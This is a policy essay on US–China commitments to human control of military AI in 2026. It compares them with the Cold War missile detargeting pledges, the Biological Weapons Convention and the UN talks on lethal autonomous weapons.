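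The term "super intelligence" adds some confusion. Researchers normally use it for AI that far surpasses people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. According to Yonhap, Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the older term, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House also reported that Xi had agreed to the new term, but official Chinese accounts in English still refer to AI. The failure of an ordinary targeting program could qualify for the incident channel if the channel covers all AI, but hardly any present weapon would qualify if it covers only systems more capable than people.

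### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent described their agreement on military AI to the television channel CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reproduces the Reuters report of the interview. He gave three versions of the commitment:

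- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

"SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Reuters attributed the agreement to Bessent and cited no joint text.

China's account of the meeting does not contain the commitment. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control. Xinhua does not mention military operations. It presents human control as something Xi called for, although it records a joint decision on another subject, an action plan for the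 relationship. China may still have accepted what Bessent described, since a short summary leaves things out. But anyone who wanted to hold China to a rule on "major military actions" would have to rely on Bessent's interview.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | Dialogue can continue; AI must stay under human control |
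| Shenzhen, November 2026 | From Bessent: human involvement in military decisions, and no autonomy for "major military actions" | From Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and made no arms control commitments. The promise still matters because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Such talks would also be an obvious opportunity to ask Russia to join the Lima commitment. The talks were still only planned when the Arms Control Association published *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear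 Risk Reduction* (2026) in December.

Trump rejected global rules on AI in the same week, consistent with his administration's earlier position. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. An understanding with Xi creates no international body and places no duties on American companies or on the other countries developing autonomous weapons.

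By late November, neither side had explained how the military commitment would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects that meeting to deal with tariff questions left over from Shenzhen. It will also be the two governments' next opportunity to publish the commitment in the same words.

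### What "major", "involved" and "autonomous" mean

Bessent's wording covers many more military decisions than the Lima statement but requires less of the person. "Control" implies that someone can determine the outcome, whereas a person can be "involved" in a decision by supplying data or watching a computer make it. Using a nuclear weapon is surely a major military action, so the new commitment overlaps with the old one. If the new wording replaced the old, the promise about nuclear weapons would be weaker.

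"Major" has no settled military meaning. It could refer to the number of troops or weapons in an operation, the likely deaths, the type of target or the risk of a wider war, and these measures can conflict. Ramming a coastguard vessel with an uncrewed boat near a disputed reef would be a small operation, but it could start a major war. A state could also divide a large campaign into thousands of small strikes and claim that none of them was major. Bessent's first version avoids this problem by covering "any" military decision, but it would also cover routine choices that armed forces already leave to software, such as how to route supplies.

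The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary was supposed to help with the two meanings of "autonomous." Under one, a weapon is autonomous only if no person takes part at any stage. Almost no weapon qualifies, because someone always switches it on. The American definition is much broader and includes some defensive systems that have been in service for decades.

Suppose a commander sends 500 drones to destroy the air defence radars along a coast. Jamming cuts their radio links, and the drones find the radars and divide them up among themselves. The commander has complied with Bessent's third version, because a person launched the operation. The second version is harder to satisfy, because software chose every target in what was clearly a major action. The commander could reply that having set the type of target, the area and the duration counts as human control, and some governments would accept that.

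Automated missile defence raises the opposite difficulty, because a strict rule would forbid something that few people want to ban. A warship facing dozens of incoming missiles may have only seconds to respond, so the American Aegis system has a mode in which it selects and fires at targets without waiting for approval. The crew is still involved, because it turns the mode on and can turn it off. One interception is hardly a major military action, but the same system could shoot down an airliner or a rival's patrol aircraft by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two American Patriot batteries, both with crews, mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

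A program that only recommends targets would be the easiest to reconcile with the agreement and might do the most harm. It could propose a thousand targets for the first day of an air campaign, and officers could approve each one after a few seconds. Because a person approved every target and no weapon acted autonomously, the operation would satisfy all three of Bessent's versions, even if the officers had no real chance to notice a mistake.

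### Steps proposed by American and Chinese experts

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) combines an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. Starting from particular uses rather than a general formula lets governments agree on an example without first agreeing on a definition. They might accept automatic missile defence, rule out automatic retaliation, and leave drone swarms for later. Each decision would also help clarify what they meant by human control.

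A list of uses would give commanders more guidance than the word "major" does, though it would still have gaps. New weapons would appear that weren't on it, and each government would try to keep its most useful systems classed as acceptable. The United States might protect automated ship defence, and China might protect swarms that can keep fighting after American jamming has cut their communications.

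Defining shared categories of AI incidents and giving advance notice of exercises that use autonomous systems would be more modest steps. Neither would require a government to give up a weapon, which makes them easier to agree on but limits what they can achieve.

### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan's term "confidence-building measures" fits the September dialogue and channel, which would not change the balance of AI power between the two countries. It is a worse fit for the Shenzhen commitment, which Bessent announced two weeks after Lonergan's article appeared. A rule against autonomous systems in major military actions would restrict what armed forces do, so in substance it is a limit on use. But the commitment has no checks and lacks the agreed text that a political declaration normally has.

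Lonergan thinks both countries have a reason to want such measures despite their rivalry, because both expect large military benefits from AI and worry about its role in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule. The two governments may therefore disagree about what counts as an AI incident, and China might want to use the channel to complain about chatbots and political content.

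The Cold War offers encouraging precedents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours, so the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on missile warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war.

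The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is probably the best model for encounters between autonomous weapons. American and Soviet warships had been colliding and practising attacks on each other. The agreement required captains to keep clear and forbade them to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries then met every year to review what had happened. Serious incidents became less common, though relations were also improving for other reasons in the early 1970s. The officers at those meetings commanded or had commanded ships, and wanted to avoid collisions whatever their governments thought of each other. The US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy negotiated the AI channel, and nobody has announced whether military officers will run it.

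The US-China record is less encouraging. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had a telephone link for such occasions. The two countries also set up a hotline as part of their 2015 agreement on cyber theft. Chinese officials have long suspected that safety measures let American ships and aircraft operate close to China at less risk. They may likewise see Bessent's call for transparency as a request for the weaker side to reveal more than it gains.

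With AI, a government could attack deliberately and then report a software fault, which is another problem that the 1971 agreement largely avoided. The other side would have little way to test the excuse without examining the software, and neither country would allow that. It might also disbelieve a report of a real malfunction. A channel can still help in that case, because a warning sent before any damage is more credible than an explanation afterwards, and recalling the remaining drones would be more convincing still.

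The Cold War measures worked best when the two sides had agreed in advance what to report and already feared the same accident. The United States and China may well share that kind of fear about nuclear weapons. They have not yet published even a list of the events that should prompt a call about military AI more broadly.

### The four questions

The Lima commitment is the clearest of the three because everyone can recognise the use of a nuclear weapon, even if the meaning of human control is unsettled. The Shenzhen commitment depends on three undefined words, and the officials who negotiated it have not said which of Bessent's versions is authoritative. The incident channel is easy to describe as equipment, but its purpose depends on what counts as an "incident".

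A violation of the Shenzhen commitment would cause visible damage but leave little evidence of who had made the decision. Wreckage might show that a drone carried software for choosing targets, but not whether it had used that software or whether an officer had approved the strike. Very fast or closely coordinated attacks would be suspicious, though people could have planned them in advance. If one side failed to report an incident, the other would find out only by discovering the incident itself.

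The two governments have not arranged any checks, so at present each can comply without disclosing anything. To prove that people had been involved in an operation, an armed force would have to show its orders, communication logs and rules of engagement, which would help an enemy plan for the next battle. Reporting an incident would also help a rival, by revealing which systems fail and under what conditions. Each side is therefore likely to report mainly incidents that the other has already seen.

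Countries have more to gain from cheating on a broader commitment to human control. A leader has little reason in normal times to let AI make the nuclear decision. But swarms that can choose targets after losing contact with their operators could be decisive in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would expect heavy jamming. An armed force that had to keep a person in contact with every drone could lose to one that did not, and might discover the violation only during the battle. Concealing an incident brings a smaller benefit, mostly avoiding embarrassment and protecting a secret.

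## Pledges without inspection on missile targeting and biological weapons

Neither the United States nor China could check the other's compliance with the Lima statement, and the same was true of their 1998 agreement not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The United States and Russia had made a similar agreement in 1994. No government is known to have broken these targeting pledges, but none has had much reason to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start. A ban on automated nuclear launch resembles both the targeting pledges and the convention in some ways.

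### What the targeting pledges changed

A long-range missile flies to coordinates in its guidance system. Launch computers store several sets of coordinates, and during the Cold War the everyday setting was a target from the war plan. On 14 January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that they would change this setting by 30 May. In their declaration (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994), they promised to stop running their nuclear forces "day-to-day" as if the two countries were enemies. The phrase "day-to-day" limited the pledge to the everyday setting, so it did not affect the war plans.

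The White House (1994) explained that three of the four types of US strategic missile, Trident I, Trident II and Peacekeeper, would hold no targeting information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so the United States set it to points in the ocean. The wartime targets were stored nearby.

Russia put its missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan". Bruce Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that the missiles still had their wartime targets in memory. The General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds with a single order over a computer network. Waller (1997), in *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative*, quotes a Russian admiral who said that submarines could retarget their missiles within an hour without returning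 to base.

Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian defence journalist, disagreed with Blair about the details. He thought that Russian missiles normally received their targets along with the launch signal, so Russia had very little to remove. In The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, he also wrote that Minuteman missiles would take a while to retarget, whereas Blair said that American missiles could be retargeted as quickly as Russian ones. On either account, the pledge would hardly have delayed a Russian attack.

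### Why nobody could confirm them

Satellites can't detect a missile's target setting, because it is stored in a computer. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, admitted in a 1996 letter to Congress that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, quoted the letter in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (1997). To check the setting directly, an inspector would have had to examine the missile's memory, which could also reveal the war plan, and the result would have been out of date as soon as someone sent a new order.

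In The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*, Vladimir Kozin, a Russian Foreign Ministry official, described a possible way to verify missile targeting. Each side would attach tamper-proof electronic tags to the other's missile computers and read them by satellite. A tag that showed only whether the target setting had changed would keep the targets secret. But it would give only seconds of warning, and Kozin conceded that tags would hardly work on submerged submarines.

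Clinton spoke as if there were no doubt. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) includes Weldon's list of 130 occasions when the president gave such assurances, often saying that no Russian missiles were pointed at American children. Waller counted at least 33 statements by Clinton or his vice president that no nuclear missiles at all targeted the United States, although China had rejected a targeting agreement. Weldon and Waller wanted the country to build missile defences, so they had a motive to belittle the pledge. But Ron Dellums, the Democrat who opposed Weldon's demand for a formal certification, also accepted that some of what Weldon wanted certified was impossible to verify.

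### What the pledges achieved

The main practical argument for the pledges was that a missile launched by accident would not hit a city. Blair agreed that an American missile would land in the ocean, but said that a Russian one would automatically switch back to its primary wartime target. If so, the pledges did not protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch.

The pledge also did nothing about false alarms, which could lead a government to launch on purpose. In January 1995, eight months after the deadline, Russian forces mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and Yeltsin held an emergency conference on whether to respond. If he had ordered a launch, his forces would have restored the targets as a routine part of carrying out the order.

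China at first refused to make a similar pledge unless the United States also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. This demand had blocked an agreement before Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington in 1997, according to *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998). Clinton did not agree to the condition, and China dropped it in June 1998. The two countries promised not to target weapons "under their respective control" at each other (White House, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit*, 1998). When reporters asked what that phrase covered, Clinton's national security adviser said it meant all missiles under American control and declined to be more specific (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998).

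Clinton said that the agreement would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. He could not have known that, because nobody outside China could tell what it had done to its missiles. Jiang made the more modest and probably more accurate claim that the agreement showed the two countries to be "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*.

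Removing warheads from missiles would have done more than a promise not to aim them. In May 1997, Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that he would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports that his aides quickly explained he had meant only to stop aiming the missiles at those countries. Putting warheads back on missiles takes far longer than re-aiming them, and other countries might see the work being done. Removing the warheads would also have left Russia less able to retaliate quickly, which is a good reason to think that Yeltsin's aides were changing the pledge itself, not just clarifying his wording.

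The pledges have lasted because they are easy to keep. In January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that none of their nuclear weapons were "targeted at each other or at any other State", in a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project.

### The ban on biological weapons

The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also prohibits having them. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*. The text, which the National Academies Press reprints, commits each member "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" any germ or toxin whose type or quantity has no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people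 against an attack. The same ban covers any weapon or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans agents according to their purpose and does not list particular germs, so it also covers agents discovered since. But a ban based on purpose makes violations hard to recognise. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and it can use the same equipment for both.

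The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments were willing to do without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. Richard Nixon had already renounced the American biological arsenal in 1969. A member that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

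### The Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official keepers. Around the time it joined, it was expanding its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year if war had come.

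In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The KGB confiscated hospital records, though two local pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples.

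Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the meat story credible, then led a team to investigate it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from a military laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

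Sverdlovsk left much more evidence than a treaty violation normally would, but outsiders still took 13 years to establish what had happened. The programme continued to grow in the 1980s despite strong suspicion. The West learned its true scale from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989.

It is still unclear what biological weapons would have added to thousands of Soviet nuclear warheads. But Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth a great deal of money and risk, and many Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. The American decision to give up its biological weapons may even have made them more attractive, since it left the Soviet Union as the only superpower that had them.

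American politicians doubted that Russia had stopped developing biological weapons. In 1995, the House of Representatives voted 244 to 180 to withhold aid for destroying former Soviet nuclear weapons unless Clinton certified that Russia had no offensive biological programme, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*. American and British experts had visited several civilian sites by then, but Russia never opened its main military ones. Since 2021, the State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

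### The failure of the verification protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol for checking compliance. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and plants, and international officials could have visited these sites and investigated suspected violations. Supporters wanted to make governments less confident that they could cheat without being caught, though they did not expect the measures to find every hidden weapon.

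The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said the United States could not support the text "even with changes" (Arms Control Association). The negotiators finished in August without agreeing even on a final report (Acronym Institute, 2001).

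Mahley had a point, because a visit to a vaccine plant can reveal valuable strains and methods without showing what the owner intends to do with them. Most of the negotiating states thought the draft protected such secrets well enough. The United States government also had its own secrets. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a small germ plant from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, but experts disagreed about whether the convention allowed it.

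The protocol might have failed anyway, because some other states were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would distinguish a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

### How a ban on automated launch compares

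AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in Lima because neither would have let AI decide on a launch. If that is right, the ban on AI launch decisions closely resembles the targeting pledges. In both cases, compliance depends on settings or software that outsiders can't see, and inspecting them would expose war plans, but a country that cheated would gain almost nothing.

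A ban on automatic nuclear launch could achieve more than the targeting pledges. A government must aim its missiles to carry out a planned nuclear attack, so it could not keep a targeting pledge in a nuclear war, but it could still leave the launch decision to humans. Abandoning the ban would also take longer than the ten seconds needed to re-aim missiles, because the government would first have to build, test and connect an automatic system, unless it had already done so in secret and only had to switch the system on.

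The ban on automated launch is more like the Biological Weapons Convention in that a state could secretly prepare to break it. Software that checks and transmits launch orders can be legitimate, as a vaccine plant can, but a small change might allow it to issue orders too. A government that suspected its rival of automating launches might automate its own, just as Soviet officials made biological weapons assuming that the Americans were still making them too. But automation would probably take far fewer people than Biopreparat employed, so fewer could defect and reveal it. It also would not cause an accident as visible as the Sverdlovsk outbreak unless the system failed and launched a missile.

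Leaders have a strong reason to comply, because the retaliation for such a failure would fall on their own country. Biological weapons had to stay secret, but a government that wanted automatic retaliation to deter an attack would have a reason to announce it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, because the system was also useful for reassuring its own leaders.

The gain from breaking a pledge not to automate launches could also change, because automation becomes more tempting as warning times shrink. A crisis doesn't make it more tempting to aim missiles in advance, since they will always be quick to re-aim. The targeting pledges are therefore a good precedent only as long as leaders expect to have time to decide whether to launch.

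### The four questions

| | Targeting pledges | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| **How clear is the definition?** | Clear for the everyday setting, but a missile with wartime targets in memory complies | Clear for finished weapons; unclear for research, where legality depends on purpose |
| **What trace does a violation leave?** | None that outsiders can see before a launch | Plants that look civilian, occasional accidents, and people who may talk |
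| **What do checks reveal?** | Possibly the war plan, unless a device reports only that a setting has changed | Commercial secrets and weaknesses in defences against disease |
| **What does a cheater gain?** | Seconds or minutes, or up to an hour for submarines | A secret arsenal that its rivals have given up |

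## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The states that negotiated a protocol on biological weapons already had a ban and wanted a way to check compliance, whereas governments discussing autonomous weapons are still arguing about what to ban. Since 2014, most of that argument has taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its 128 members can add protocols on new weapons, but they decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

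### Why the definition is hard

Armed forces have long used weapons that operate partly without human control. A homing torpedo steers itself towards a ship, and a sea mine explodes when a ship sets it off. A definition of autonomous weapons therefore has to cover which choices a person must make and how specific those choices must be. An officer who orders an attack on one particular tank has chosen the target. If the officer orders an attack on any tank in a valley, software chooses the target. An order to attack the three tanks nearest a bridge falls between these two cases.

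A definition also has to classify weapons either by what they can do or by what they did in a particular attack. Classifying them by ability includes many weapons that soldiers normally control by hand, while classifying them by attack depends on how soldiers used them, which outsiders can rarely see.

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, in which diplomats, officers and lawyers represent their governments, agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons by what they are able to do. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description. Such a weapon is a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

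Aurel Sari, who wrote that analysis, doubts that the description settles much. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning those the weapon needed to work. They left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text covers components "operating together", which could include any sensor or computer on a network that might help find a target. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same thing. If Sari is right, states may have to review the legality of equipment that is not usually considered a weapon.

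The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, defines autonomous weapons as those that select their own targets once activated. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive applies to both kinds, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, as the annotated text from the think tank CNAS (2023) shows. It bans neither kind, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

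In 2022, China turned its narrow 2018 description into a list of five traits that would make an autonomous weapon "unacceptable". Such a weapon is lethal, has no human control, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of the target or conditions, and learns new abilities on its own in ways that people do not expect. China appears to consider a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five traits. It considers weapons acceptable if people can always control and suspend them.

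The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, accepts the expert group's description but wants stricter rules. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships.

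### Three test systems

The first system is a ship's missile defence, such as the American Phalanx gun, which, like Aegis, has an automatic mode. It probably meets the expert group's description, because it could also hit an aircraft with people on board. The Pentagon classes such a weapon as autonomous but exempts it from senior review if operators supervise it and it defends a ship or base against a sudden or massed attack. China's list would not cover it, because the crew can switch it off. The ICRC would allow it, because an incoming missile is military by nature.

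A radar-seeking munition leaves more of the choice to software. Israel's Harpy flies to an area, circles for hours and dives into any radar whose signal matches one in its library. A person chooses the type of target and the area, but not the individual radar. In den Bosch explained in a United Nations transcript from September 2026 that a system still counts as autonomous if it decides which objects to attack within a category that people have set. The Harpy would normally be autonomous under the American directive too, though a commander could argue that all the radars of one air defence battery are a "specific target group".

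The ICRC would let a radar-hunting munition attack military radars, but not a civilian airport's radar that an air force had borrowed, because the airport's radar is a military target only while the air force uses it. China's list wouldn't cover the munition, even if nobody could recall it, because the munition attacks only radars and doesn't learn.

The third system is a drone that loses its radio link. An operator marks an armoured vehicle on a screen, jamming cuts the link, and the drone follows the vehicle's image and hits it. Neither the expert group nor the Pentagon would call this autonomous, because a person selected the target. But if the drone could find another vehicle after losing sight of the first, it would be autonomous under both definitions. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 explicitly forbade uncrewed semi-autonomous systems to choose new targets after losing contact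 with their operators.

| | Ship's missile defence | Radar-hunting munition | Drone that loses its link |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CCW expert group** | Autonomous if it can also kill people | Autonomous | Autonomous only if it can choose a new target |
| **Directive 3000.09** | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Autonomous, unless an operator selected a specific group of radars | Semi-autonomous if it can attack only the operator's target |
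| **China's list** | Acceptable | Not "unacceptable" | Not "unacceptable" |
| **ICRC proposal** | Legal | Legal against military radars, within limits | Legal against military vehicles; illegal if it can choose people to attack |

The American, expert group and ICRC texts largely agree on which weapons are autonomous, and differ mainly on what should be done about them. China's list differs in covering hardly any weapon a state would want. A weapon that kills regardless of its target is already illegal, and few commanders would buy one they could never stop. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but a ban based on its own description would barely restrict its forces.

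### Banning some weapons and limiting others

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This would let a state keep its missile defences while giving up weapons that target people.

The expert group used this structure in its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The draft bans autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Nearly all of this repeats existing law. For the rest, it asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it:

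- Target type: states should limit the types of target and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and restrict its use to "military objects".
- Area: the weapon should stay within a defined perimeter.
- Duration: states should limit how long it can operate.
- Supervision: a responsible chain of command should run it, and a person should assess the legal obligations. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it goes.

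The limits on area and duration matter because a weapon that searches a wide area for hours will encounter more things it could mistake for a target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar-hunting munition encounters one misleading civilian signal per 1,000 square kilometres per hour. It would encounter about one such signal every 20 missions if it searched 100 square kilometres for half an hour, but about 12 per mission if it searched 2,000 square kilometres for six hours. The commander's original information also becomes less reliable the longer the weapon flies, since a column of army trucks may have left and refugees may have taken its place.

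The supervision rules do not require anyone to watch the weapon or be able to recall it. States may instead fit a device that destroys or disables it, so a drone that nobody could stop for an hour might comply if it then destroyed itself. Most of these rules are also worded more weakly than the bans, using "should" rather than "prohibited".

The ICRC's two additions would go beyond existing law. It wants to limit targets to military objectives by nature because other objects can lose their military role. Soldiers may borrow a bus and return it before a weapon strikes, whereas a tank keeps its military role. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could choose people as targets without a serious risk of illegal attacks. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. By July 2026 the chair's draft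 no longer restricted the type of target, and it did not ban targeting people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for such a ban, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

### From 2014 to the September 2026 report

CCW members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014 and created the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. At the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, supporters of a treaty tried to start negotiations but failed, mainly because of opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK.

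In 2023 the members told the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let it draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) describes how delegates were still disputing the definition in 2025, including whether to keep the word "lethal". That September, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states agreed a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them.

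The group adopted its final report by consensus after late cuts. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still wanted the report to become the basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia also welcomed the report, but wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

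### The Seventh Review Conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was the CCW's last realistic chance to start work on one before that date. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo supported its request.

Support for a treaty was broad, but published counts differ in which countries they cover and what they treat as support. Edwards reports Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against. That count covers countries worldwide, including some outside the CCW. Halfway through the conference, the campaign announced a lower figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist says those 98 either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating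 one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

The talks required consensus, so the size of the majority hardly mattered. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates then moved the talks into informal sessions so that Russia could not block them (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, citing Politico and NPR). The month after the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

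Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules, along with Russia and the United States. Israel has long argued in the CCW that autonomous weapons can make attacks more precise and that new restrictions would be premature. The Europeans were also divided, with France suggesting a hybrid document with some binding parts and Germany supporting an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. China had told the preparatory meeting only that it wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

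By the evening of Friday 20 November, the planned last day, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They announced an agreement at 4:30 the next morning. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland had softened their positions in the final hours because, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing.

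The expert group's mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument.

The word "elaborate" lets each side claim that it gave up little. UN bodies have used it to describe drafting treaties, including the 2024 cybercrime convention, but in that case governments had already agreed that they wanted a convention. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a mandate to begin drafting, in a statement that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in banning weapons that target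 people.

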